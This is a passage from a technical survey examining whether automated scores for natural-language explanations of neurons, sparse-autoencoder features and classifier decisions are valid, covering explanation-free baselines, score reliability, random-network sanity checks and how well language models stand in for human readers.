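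The stored fuzzing runs fail the first condition because the language models scored 0.838 and the count rule scored 0.969. This doesn't show that the explanations are bad or that the models counted marks. A score of 0.838 on these items could come from a simulator that relied entirely on an excellent explanation, or from one on which the explanation had no effect.

The standard is only as strict as the rules a researcher thinks of trying. Chen wants researchers to specify the rules in advance, because a rule chosen for its results will look better than it is. A pass also doesn't show how much the explanation helped. If the best rule scores 0.97, a simulator that scores 0.98 with the real explanation and 0.96 with a shuffled one would pass, although the explanation made almost no difference. The difference that Hase and Bansal reported would show this, so it would be useful to publish it alongside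 the pass or fail result.

### Did the simulators use the clues?

There is little evidence that simulators generally use these clues. Chen checked the answers of the two language models behind nearly all the GPT-2 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. If a model relies on the middle token, it should reject more of the activating texts in which that token is unmarked. Gemini accepted such texts 24 percentage points less often than other activating texts in the same run. For Llama the difference was 3.6 points, which could be chance. Texts with a peak away from the middle may be harder to judge, but then Llama should have had trouble with them too.

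Neither model seemed to use the number of marks. There were 613 activating texts with exactly $n$ marks, which the count rule gets wrong. Both models accepted these about as often as other activating texts.

Chen ran a more direct test by removing the clues, giving each inactive text the marks of an activating text of the same length and leaving the words, order and explanations unchanged. On these items, the count rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499 and the middle-token rule's from 0.979 to 0.494. Llama, run on Chen's own computers, scored 0.861 on the original items, and its score changed by only −0.001 on the altered ones (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003).

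Both versions of the test used the same explanations and the same model. Llama scored below the best rule with the original marks, failing the first condition, but passed with matched marks, where it scored far above the same rules. Llama evidently had another way of answering, but nobody could have known this from the original score.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was no longer available, so Chen replaced it with Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's score was 0.028 higher without the clues. This result is less reliable because a quarter of Gemma's replies were in the wrong format, and only 386 of the 500 features had usable scores in both versions.

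### Windows without a fixed middle

For simulation, Chen built new test windows for 49 GPT-2 features from ordinary web text. Most features had ten 64-token windows. The feature was active in five of them, with its peak at a random position, and the other five were random text. Predicting activity in the middle of these windows gives a correlation of 0.003.

| Simulator or prediction | Correlation |
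|---|---|
| Jev, real explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Best single position for each feature, chosen using the true activations | 0.171 |
| True average of each window | 0.166 |

Both simulators relied on the explanation, and both did much better than the rules that always predict activity at the same position in every window. The last two rows are harder to beat because they use the true activations. Of the two simulators, only Jev is clearly better than the best position for each feature, and most of its score comes from finding the right tokens within a window. Its lead over the true averages is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the paper.

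These results show that a simulator can meet the standard, but Jev is an odd choice for the demonstration because its makers have not published its design or training data, and Chen does not recommend it over other simulators. Chen also tried two small open models of the same type as Jev on OpenAI's neurons, and the models scored no better with real explanations than with shuffled ones.

Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's 17-token windows. The drop to 0.331 looks like the effect of losing the clue in the middle. To check this, Chen cut windows around the same occurrences of 43 features in four ways:

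| | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in the middle | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Peak at a random position | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Putting the peak in the middle gave Jev an obvious clue but did not help it. Its score fell by about 0.08 when the clue was removed, because the windows were also longer. This fits Bai and Ma's finding that excerpt length has a large effect on scores for features.

Chen recommends that benchmarks report the best explanation-free rule next to every score, choose marks for inactive texts from the same distribution as for activating ones, and cut windows at random positions. They should also report separately how well a simulator predicts differences within an excerpt. Chen also recommends including the special token that marks the beginning of a text when computing activations, since any simulator would score badly against incorrect activations. When Chen recomputed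 activations on Neuronpedia's windows, their median correlation with the published ones was 0.082 without the token and 0.978 with it.

### Rankings

A clue that raised every score by the same amount would not change the order of features. To test whether the middle-token clue changes the order, Chen compared Jev's scores for 49 features on the original windows with Jev's scores on new windows without the clue, and with the scores from always predicting the middle token. The rank correlations were 0.73 and 0.51, respectively. The original ranking therefore partly reflects how the windows were cut, but it is closer to the ranking without the clue. The test did not show harm by the criterion Chen had set in advance.

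Chen tried the test on data with a planted clue, made by repeating the middle token of each window. The test detected no harm in any of 200 attempts, even when every feature had the clue. But the clue mostly raised scores without changing their order, so there was little harm to detect. Nobody knows whether the test would detect a real reordering.

Chen could check only one published comparison of dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues found that a Gemma dictionary with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher in fuzzing than one with 16,000. The count rule scores 0.028 lower on the larger dictionary, so a simulator that counted marks would have narrowed the published gap. Matching the marks changed the gap in Llama's scores by only 0.004. However, the smaller dictionary scored higher with Llama both before and after the change, and either gap could be due to chance. The result suggests that the marks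 have little effect on the comparison, but it doesn't confirm that the larger dictionary scores higher.

### Answering from the class names

A rule that counts marks shows what someone could score without an explanation. In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a replication of *ConSim* that measured language models' scores when they had no explanation. In the original study, they had found that concepts barely helped a simulator that could see the real class names.

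The replication used six datasets, including news articles, film reviews, biographies and comments labelled by emotion. The simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers tested concepts, lists of word weights from LIME, and short reasons written by another language model. The concepts described each class as a whole and, in some prompts, also the decisions on the 20 learning examples. The word weights and written reasons came only with the learning examples. No explanation accompanied the texts whose class the simulator had to predict.

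For Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, average scores were between about 0.64 and 0.68 with or without explanations. Concepts generally added one to three percentage points. LIME helped only Qwen, and the written reasons did not reliably help any of them. Llama did worse with explanations in all five comparisons, and significantly worse in four. The *ALMANACS* benchmark had reported in 2023 that explanations gave no average gain over a control without explanations.

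As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, half the test items were ones that the subject model had got wrong, so always giving the correct class would score 0.5. But on several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 with nothing except a description of the task and the names of the classes. Let $A$ be the share of the subject model's correct answers that the simulator matches, and $B$ the share of its errors. A score of 0.7 means that

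$$\tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}B = 0.7$$

Since $A$ can't be more than 1, $B$ must be at least 0.4, which means the simulator predicted the exact wrong class for at least 40% of the errors without having seen any of the subject model's decisions. If it matched only 90% of the correct answers, it must have predicted half the errors.

The likely reason is that the same texts mislead both models. A biography of a surgeon who mostly writes about general patient care may look like a physician's to both the simulator and the subject model. Balancing right and wrong answers stops readers from scoring well just by knowing the correct answers, but they can still score well if they make the same mistakes as the subject model. Two language models trained on similar text may share more mistakes than a student and a small classifier do, so balancing may work less well when the reader is a model.

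The simulators judged more than 90% of IMDB film reviews correctly when given only the task description, but they matched the subject model about half the time with every type of prompt. As intended, the balancing exposed simulators that judged the reviews instead of using what the examples and explanations showed about the model.

Across all the datasets, any two types of prompt led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time, whether or not they contained explanations. Even very different explanations could lead to the same score. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder's main concept for dentists included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Singular value decomposition gave a concept with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against "dentist". Qwen averaged 0.712 with either method.

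Poché and colleagues also tried telling Qwen to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed, but its scores generally fell. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues had suspected that some people also used their own judgement despite similar warnings.

These results may arise because simulators rely mostly on their own knowledge of the task, or because the explanations add little to that knowledge. Explanations helped most with the emotion labels, where it is hard to tell anger from annoyance and the subject model itself is often wrong. This fits the idea that simulators use explanations when they can't easily solve the task alone. But Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that simulators ignore explanations on the easier tasks.

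### Hiding the names

The original study replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to work out what each label means from the examples or the explanation.

To test the remedy, Poché and colleagues wrote explanations that only name the class the subject model predicts, such as "surgeon". These are useless when the simulator can see the real names, and scores with them differed from those without explanations by only 0.002 on average. With hidden names, the same explanations raised the average score by 0.138, more than any real method. The sparse autoencoder came second, with a gain of about 0.116. Much of this gain could come from revealing what the labels mean, and the experiment can't measure how much.

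Leakage-adjusted scores, which Hase and colleagues introduced in 2020, deal with explanations that give away the answer to one question, but here the explanation gives away the key to all of them. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because "operations" and "scalpel" point to "surgeon" just as clearly. Removing every such word would be unfair, since a good explanation of why a model predicts "surgeon" may have to mention operations.

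Poché and colleagues recommend including class-name explanations as a baseline whenever the labels are hidden. They also recommend testing more of the subject model's errors, choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and reporting the size of each gain for several simulators. Unfamiliar tasks serve the same purpose as the aliens in Lage and colleagues' experiment, because nobody could know an alien's diet in advance. Such tasks are harder to find when the simulator is a language model trained on much of the internet.

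The simulators in the replication had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step before answering. Poché and colleagues advise using better models where possible, but warn that their findings may not apply to those models. A stronger model might be better at imitating a classifier whose answers differ from its own. It would also be better at solving the task from the class names, leaving even less for the explanation to add.

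## Using the scores to rank features and dictionaries

Hase and Bansal kept each network fixed and tested which of five kinds of explanation, including LIME and Anchor, best helped students predict its output. Researchers often use automated scores differently, treating the quality of the explanations as evidence about the thing explained. When sparse autoencoder features scored higher than neurons in 2023, researchers concluded that features are more interpretable, and Karvonen and colleagues use an average score to compare whole dictionaries.

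Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had made a similar comparison of nine vision models using people's accuracy. But they explained every unit with reference images chosen by a fixed rule, whereas the quality of a written description also depends on the skill of its writer.

Suppose that the features of one dictionary average 0.80 in detection and those of another average 0.75. To conclude that the first dictionary is more interpretable, one has to assume that:

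- the explainer described both sets of features equally well
- the test items were equally hard for both
- the score would have been lower if the features had reflected nothing that the subject model learned.

### Bad descriptions and bad features

A low score can mean that the explainer described a clear feature poorly, or that the feature has no clear description. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to tell these cases apart by giving each description four scores:

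- **Clarity:** a language model writes texts from the description, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more than random natural texts do.
- **Responsiveness:** the model rates natural texts for whether they express the described concept. The researchers drop the doubtful ones and check whether the feature is more active on texts that express it.
- **Purity:** with the same ratings, they check how exclusively the feature's strongest activations fall on texts that express the concept.
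- **Faithfulness:** they change the feature's activation while the subject model writes, and measure how much more often the concept turns up.

Clarity and responsiveness are both $|2P - 1|$, where $P$ is the chance that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a text without it. Purity is average precision. If five texts are ranked from highest to lowest activation and the concept appears in the first, second and fifth, purity is the average of 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, or about 0.87.

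One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Sentences written from that description did not activate the feature, so clarity was low, while responsiveness and purity were high. This pattern suggests that the feature is good but its description is imprecise. The description of another feature captured its main concept, but the feature also responded to unrelated things, and only its purity was low. Puri and colleagues took this as a sign that the feature is polysemantic.

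The diagnosis is not always so clear, because purity also depends on the description. An overly broad description can lower purity, and a feature that responds to two unrelated things can be perfectly pure if the description names both.

The scores also show how much depends on the explainer. Puri and colleagues compared two dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, using Neuronpedia's descriptions and their own:

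| Descriptions | Features in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The smaller dictionary ranks higher when both dictionaries use the same set of descriptions, whichever set that is. But the ranking reverses on all three scores if the smaller dictionary uses Neuronpedia's descriptions and the larger one uses the new descriptions.

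Using the same explainer for both dictionaries doesn't settle which is better. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries have narrower features, which are harder to describe exactly. In SAEBench, scores generally rose with dictionary size, possibly because an inexact description lowers a detection score on random texts less than it lowers a clarity score. Comparisons of features with neurons are also mixed. In the same layer, neurons had higher average clarity than features from the smaller dictionary (0.67 versus 0.57) but lower average purity (0.61 versus 0.69).

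High simulation scores don't guarantee purity. Puri and colleagues took descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selected the 10% with the highest simulation scores. These were only slightly better than the whole sample in clarity and responsiveness, and worse in purity.

### Scoring the same features again

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests whether a feature keeps its score when researchers change details that shouldn't matter. The subject models were Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and the scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity. The researchers varied four things, one at a time:

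- the corpus of texts: the Pile (a mixed collection), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code
- the draw, which is the random choice of ten texts from the hundred that activate the feature most
- the explainer, Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording of the explanation, which they paraphrased three times.

To measure reliability they used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

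$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If the variance between features is 0.03 and a single feature's repeated scores have a variance of 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which the researchers call good. An ICC below 0.5 is poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
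|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation makes little difference except in fuzzing. However, drawing a new sample from the same hundred texts almost completely changes the ranking of features by simulation or purity score. The explanations stayed very similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot, so comparing them would not have revealed this change.

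Short tests may be part of the problem. Detection used ten activating and ten inactive texts per feature, whereas Paulo and colleagues used a hundred of each. By the standard formula for repeated tests, averaging the scores from five draws would raise detection's ICC on Pythia from 0.18 to about 0.52. It would not raise simulation's ICC if the true value is zero.

The researchers also compared lists of the highest-scoring features. Two random lists of ten, drawn from 250 features, share 0.4 features on average. The Jaccard index divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either, which gives about 0.02 by chance. Two lists that share five features have an index of 5/15, or 0.33, a "lift" of 16 over chance. Paraphrasing gave lifts above 40 for simulation and detection on Apertus, so the lists were nearly identical. Under new draws, the lift for simulation, detection and purity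 was around 1 or lower, so using these scores to pick the ten "most interpretable" features is close to picking at random.

The effect of changing the corpus is harder to interpret, because a feature for Python code may correctly get a different score on Wikipedia. But this can't easily explain why the top ten on the Pile and on C4 overlapped no more than expected by chance, since both corpora are largely general web text.

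Finally, the researchers compared three types of autoencoder and estimated how much of the variance came from the type and how much from the pipeline. Pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than the type did, for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% and the type for less than 7%. The type's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

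This result weakens rankings of features more than rankings of dictionaries. Average scores barely changed under most conditions, so many of the changes in individual scores must cancel out over a couple of hundred features. Two dictionaries scored with the same pipeline may therefore be comparable even if their individual features aren't. Comparing averages from different papers is riskier, because Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the corpus, though its average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69.

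Even within one pipeline, the top-ranked dictionary type can depend on the score used. On Pythia, the standard autoencoder beat the Matryoshka one by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation, the largest gap between any two types, but the two were almost equal in fuzzing. The researchers recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and reporting how stable the results are. They used one scoring model and one layer of each subject model, so the exact shares may not hold for other models or layers. A stable score can still be invalid because, as *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* points out, a clue present in every version of the test adds no variance.

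An average also gives every feature equal weight. Zhang and Wang measured each feature's share of the total activation on an input. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently active features made up 7.8% of the activation, and in some dictionaries over 30%. The features with the largest shares tended to be less interpretable. If ten of 1,000 features score 0.5 and carry 30% of the activation, and the rest score 0.9, the plain average is 0.90 but the activation-weighted average is 0.78.

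### Networks that have learned nothing

If a high average shows that a dictionary has captured what the subject model learned, a model that has learned nothing should get a low one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model and on four altered versions:

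- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for each token when it enters the model
- a control in which each token gets fresh random numbers every time it occurs.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested explanations for 100 features per autoencoder. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, and only the control was near chance. The results for trained and random networks differed more in small models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

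The control suggests that high scores can come from structure in the input that a random network preserves. The word "tasks" still enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and the layers transform it consistently, so an autoencoder can find the resulting direction and learn a feature for "tasks". Heap and colleagues generalize this argument with a simple model. If activations are a mixture $D\mathbf{z}$ of a few active features $\mathbf{z}$, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $WD\mathbf{z}$, a mixture of the same features in new directions. In their toy experiments, small random networks also seemed to make data sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects matters more in language models.

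A feature that is active on one word is easy to predict, so its high score is accurate for someone who wants to know only when it is active. But it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of what the model learned.

Heap and colleagues found a different measurement that does separate the networks. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

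The entropy of a feature's activity across tokens is zero if the feature is active on a single token, and it grows as the activity spreads. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. Some features of the trained model had both high entropy and high scores, so they responded to many different words and still had a description that worked. OpenAI's lookup table, which predicts activations from single words, had served a similar purpose in 2023. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score can't show whether dictionaries for trained models contain anything of interest.

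### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained subject model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, the decoder, which holds the features' directions, stays fixed at its random starting values. In the "soft-frozen" version, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In another baseline, the encoder's weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder are trained.

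For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, fully trained features averaged 0.90 in detection and soft-frozen ones 0.88, from a single run with 200 features each. The table shows three further measures for the same kind of autoencoder, averaged over three runs:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Recognising a concept from one feature | Changing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
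| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, but no single baseline matches them throughout. Their headline comparison uses the frozen decoder's score for recognising concepts (0.69) and the soft-frozen decoder's score for changing facts (0.73). Across layers and models, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two tasks.

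Another weakness of the detection result as evidence is that detection depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder. When the encoder's weights were random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the score did respond to learning in the part of the autoencoder that it measures.

Soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound. Each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction $\mathbf{u}$, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. It can move to $0.8\,\mathbf{u} + 0.6\,\mathbf{v}$, for example, where $\mathbf{v}$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$. Almost any direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$, so a soft-frozen feature can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target, compared with the 0.02 or so that is typical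 of two random directions.

A separate test used artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and nearly all of those were common ones. This is strong evidence against using reconstruction to judge a dictionary, though it doesn't test descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of sparse autoencoders themselves, and suggest that new types should clearly beat the frozen baselines.

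### Removing and adding labels

A score can be used for ranking only if it falls when a correct description is made wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that activates on pets. They use six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table gives recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do either.

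| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't tell "pet" from "animal", and precision can't tell it from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU singles out the right answer.

Their sanity checks apply the same idea to 18 measures. They delete half of the correct labels or add as many false ones. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units in both checks, on real units and on simulated ones that match a concept perfectly. Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve pass. Replacing the random false labels with a real broader category, such as "animal" for "pet", gave nearly the same results.

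Most failures involve rare concepts. When a concept covers more than a tenth of the inputs, every measure except recall detects the false labels.

The experiments with random networks and dictionaries used measures that often miss descriptions that are too broad. Heap and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, and Korznikov and colleagues used balanced accuracy. In one of the random networks, the explainer described a feature whose strongest activations were all on the word "tasks" as "nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs". A stricter score would rate this description lower and might separate random networks from trained ones, but only until a better explainer wrote "the word *tasks*" and scored highly again. FADE's clarity and responsiveness have the opposite bias, because they are rescaled versions of a measure that often misses descriptions that are too narrow.

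The sanity checks compare descriptions of the same unit, so they don't test whether scores can be compared across units, as a ranking requires. Oikarinen and colleagues came closer to testing this in another experiment, which took units with known functions, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, paired each with correct and incorrect descriptions, and pooled all the pairs. A perfect measure would give every correct pair a higher score than every incorrect one, even when the pairs belong to different units. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation scored 0.88, F1 scored 0.81, and correlation with OpenAI's top-and-random sampling scored only 0.66. But every unit had a correct description, so the experiment can't show whether any of the measures would rank a unit with one clear meaning above a unit with none.

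## Whether a model can stand in for a human reader

Models score explanations of neurons and features, but most of these explanations are meant for people. The argument for using a model as the reader is that a simulator is given no information about a neuron except its description, so if it predicts the activations well, the description must contain the information it needed. The argument continues that a person could use that information too, because the description is in ordinary English.

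A model can be a poor stand-in for a human reader in two ways. It may rely on knowledge or patterns that people lack. For example, the explanation "functions from the NumPy library" would help a language model pick out the right tokens in a computer program, but it wouldn't help many people who don't write code. An explanation may also help people but not the model, because the model ignores it or predicts just as well without it.

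Whether a model can stand in for a human reader also depends on what it is meant to reproduce: people's answers, how much an explanation helps them, or how they rank a set of explanations. A model that always scores 20 points higher than people would still rank explanations in the same order as people do. Researchers have tested all three kinds of agreement, but rarely in the same study.

### ALMANACS

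Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built *ALMANACS*, a benchmark in which GPT-4 reads the explanations. They call human evaluation the gold standard, but it is too slow for developers who want to try many versions of a method.

The benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. Each question describes a short scenario with five blanks, each filled with one of 15 possible phrases. Some phrases occur only in the test questions, so the reader has to generalise. None of the questions has an objectively correct answer, because otherwise a text that only taught the subject could pass for an explanation of the model.

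For each test question, GPT-4 sees the ten most similar training questions, the subject model's probability of answering yes to each, and usually an explanation for each. It then predicts the probability for the test question, which comes without an explanation. If the true probability is $y$ and the prediction is $\tilde{y}$, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$y\log\frac{y}{\tilde{y}} + (1-y)\log\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde{y}}$$

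which is zero for a perfect prediction. If the subject model answers yes with probability 0.8 and GPT-4 predicts 0.6, the divergence is about 0.09.

Mills and colleagues first checked that GPT-4 could use an explanation. They built an artificial subject model that gives every phrase a number, multiplies that number by a weight for the blank the phrase fills, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. They knew how this model worked, so they could write correct explanations by hand.

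| Explanation | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| Rough: how much each blank matters, in which direction, and its most extreme phrases | 0.30 |
| Exact: all the weights, and the numbers for the training phrases | 0.16 |

Predicting the average answer every time gave 0.41, which was better than GPT-4 did without an explanation. GPT-4 clearly used the explanations, but they gave a simple formula, so its success doesn't show that it would make good use of vaguer explanations, such as a list of influential words.

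Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation on two real subject models, the small language models Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna: similar questions that got a different answer, the model's own step-by-step reasons, and two lists of influential words, one from attention and one from integrated gradients. None of them reliably helped. The average divergence for Flan-Alpaca was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For Vicuna it was 0.08 without and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. Results on single topics varied more. The similar questions lowered the divergence from 0.19 to 0.15 for Flan-Alpaca's answers about sycophancy, while Vicuna's own reasons raised it from 0.12 to 0.27 for questions about situational awareness.

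Ten people then spent 40 hours each predicting Flan-Alpaca's answers to 1,848 prompts from five of the topics. They saw the same examples as GPT-4. Averaged over the topics, none of the types of explanation clearly helped either the people or GPT-4. Mills and colleagues count this as agreement, but it is weak evidence because the margins of error are too wide to rule out modest benefits that differ between the two. The results did differ on hiring decisions, where Flan-Alpaca's own reasons and the lists of influential words helped people, but GPT-4 did equally well without them.

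GPT-4 predicted better than people on almost every topic. Mills and colleagues infer that their benchmark is more likely to miss a useful explanation than to reward a useless one. This makes sense if GPT-4 learns more than people do from the ten examples and so needs the explanation less. However, GPT-4 might also find information in an explanation that people can't, which would make the explanation seem more useful to people than it is.

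### Models that explain their own answers

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* tests whether a model's explanations match its answers to follow-up questions. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. Language models wrote six or ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and three people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. Precision is the share of these implied answers that match the model's actual answers.

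The human readers had to follow the explanation wherever it applied and fill any gaps with common knowledge. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use them. A model that didn't know pigs are omnivores could answer that they can't without contradicting itself, but its explanation would still lose precision because it misled people. A simulator is therefore acceptable only if it reads explanations as people do.

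The paper measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. One set of questions was about facts. Each question in the other set gave two replies to a post and asked which one people had preferred.

| | Two people | A person and GPT-3.5 | A person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Preferred replies | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

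GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, so the researchers used it in place of human readers for the preferred replies. They kept human readers for the factual questions. But people often disagreed about the replies, which made their level of agreement easier for GPT-4 to match there than on the factual questions.

On the factual questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the answer, compared with 77% for GPT-3.5's. When the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure does respond to bad explanations. But it has no control without explanations, and people might have predicted many of the answers unaided. It also leaves out every question that the explanation doesn't seem to settle, whereas Hase and Bansal's test did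 not allow questions to be left out for that reason.

People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no relation to its precision (a rank correlation of 0.02). The raters agreed with each other more closely, at 0.38. Precision estimates based on at most ten questions are noisy, but a strong relation should still have been visible. The paper concludes that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more precise, and proposes training them on a simulator's score.

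*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to longer outputs. Explanations helped readers predict news summaries but were much less useful for medical suggestions. The researchers think the test may suit tasks that depend on skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge. This would make sense if a model summarises every article by similar rules, while a fact about one illness is little help in predicting what the model will say about another.

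### The same questions for people and models

Hong and Roth compared people and models more directly in their experiment with the "robot". People's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4% when they could read GPT-4's explanations. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

With explanations, weak model readers scored about 30 points higher and strong ones about 15 points higher, averaged over several subject models. These gains are not directly comparable with the human ones, because people had to guess, while a model could decline to answer if it decided that the first answer didn't settle the follow-up question. Declining apparently counted as a mistake, since the weaker model scored 40.5% on one type of question without an explanation, below the 50% expected from random guessing.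 Some of the models' gain may therefore come from answering more often.

On the questions that people also answered, the model reader's prediction matched the person's 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. Random guessing would give 50% agreement. The match is much less encouraging than the kappa of 0.486 between GPT-4 and people on factual questions, but *Do Models Explain Themselves?* asked readers what an explanation implies, while Hong and Roth asked them to predict what the robot would say next. Readers can agree on what a text means and still predict its author's behaviour differently.

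The type of follow-up question affected people's accuracy much more than the explanation did. Before seeing explanations, they were right 82% of the time when the follow-up changed a word like "some" to "all", but only 36% when it reversed an assumption of the original question. Their written comments show how an explanation can mislead. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

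Results also differ from one model reader to another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations that two Qwen models gave of their own behaviour, before and after extra training. Five models read them, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. The original explanations helped none of the readers. The later ones helped the weak readers and hurt the strong ones, because they made confident and specific claims that were often wrong. A study with only one reader could have found either effect. It isn't obvious whether people would be affected like the weak readers or the strong ones, as they may have less knowledge than a strong model but be less likely than a weak one to accept an explanation.

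Hong and Roth found a similar problem when they compared explanations of answers about a passage of text. Quoting the most influential sentence raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy at predicting Llama-3-8B's answers by 17 points. When another model rewrote the selected evidence as a fluent sentence, the gain was under 2 points. The main pattern held with DeepSeek-R1 as the reader. But when Hong and Roth trained a small student model on the explanations instead, its gains from quoted evidence were only weakly related to GPT-5-mini's, or ran in the opposite direction. If two automated readers rank explanations in opposite orders, at most one of them can match the human ranking. Hong and Roth leave open how closely any model's predictions follow human ones.

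Agreement between model readers can also be misleading. The four simulators in the replication by Poché and colleagues agreed on film reviews because they all mostly judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the subject model's answers. The simulator's prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns against this and notes that the subject model makes mistakes.

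### Crowdsourced scores for neurons

A reader's own judgement causes less trouble with neurons than with film reviews, so the main question is whether people and models apply a description in the same way.

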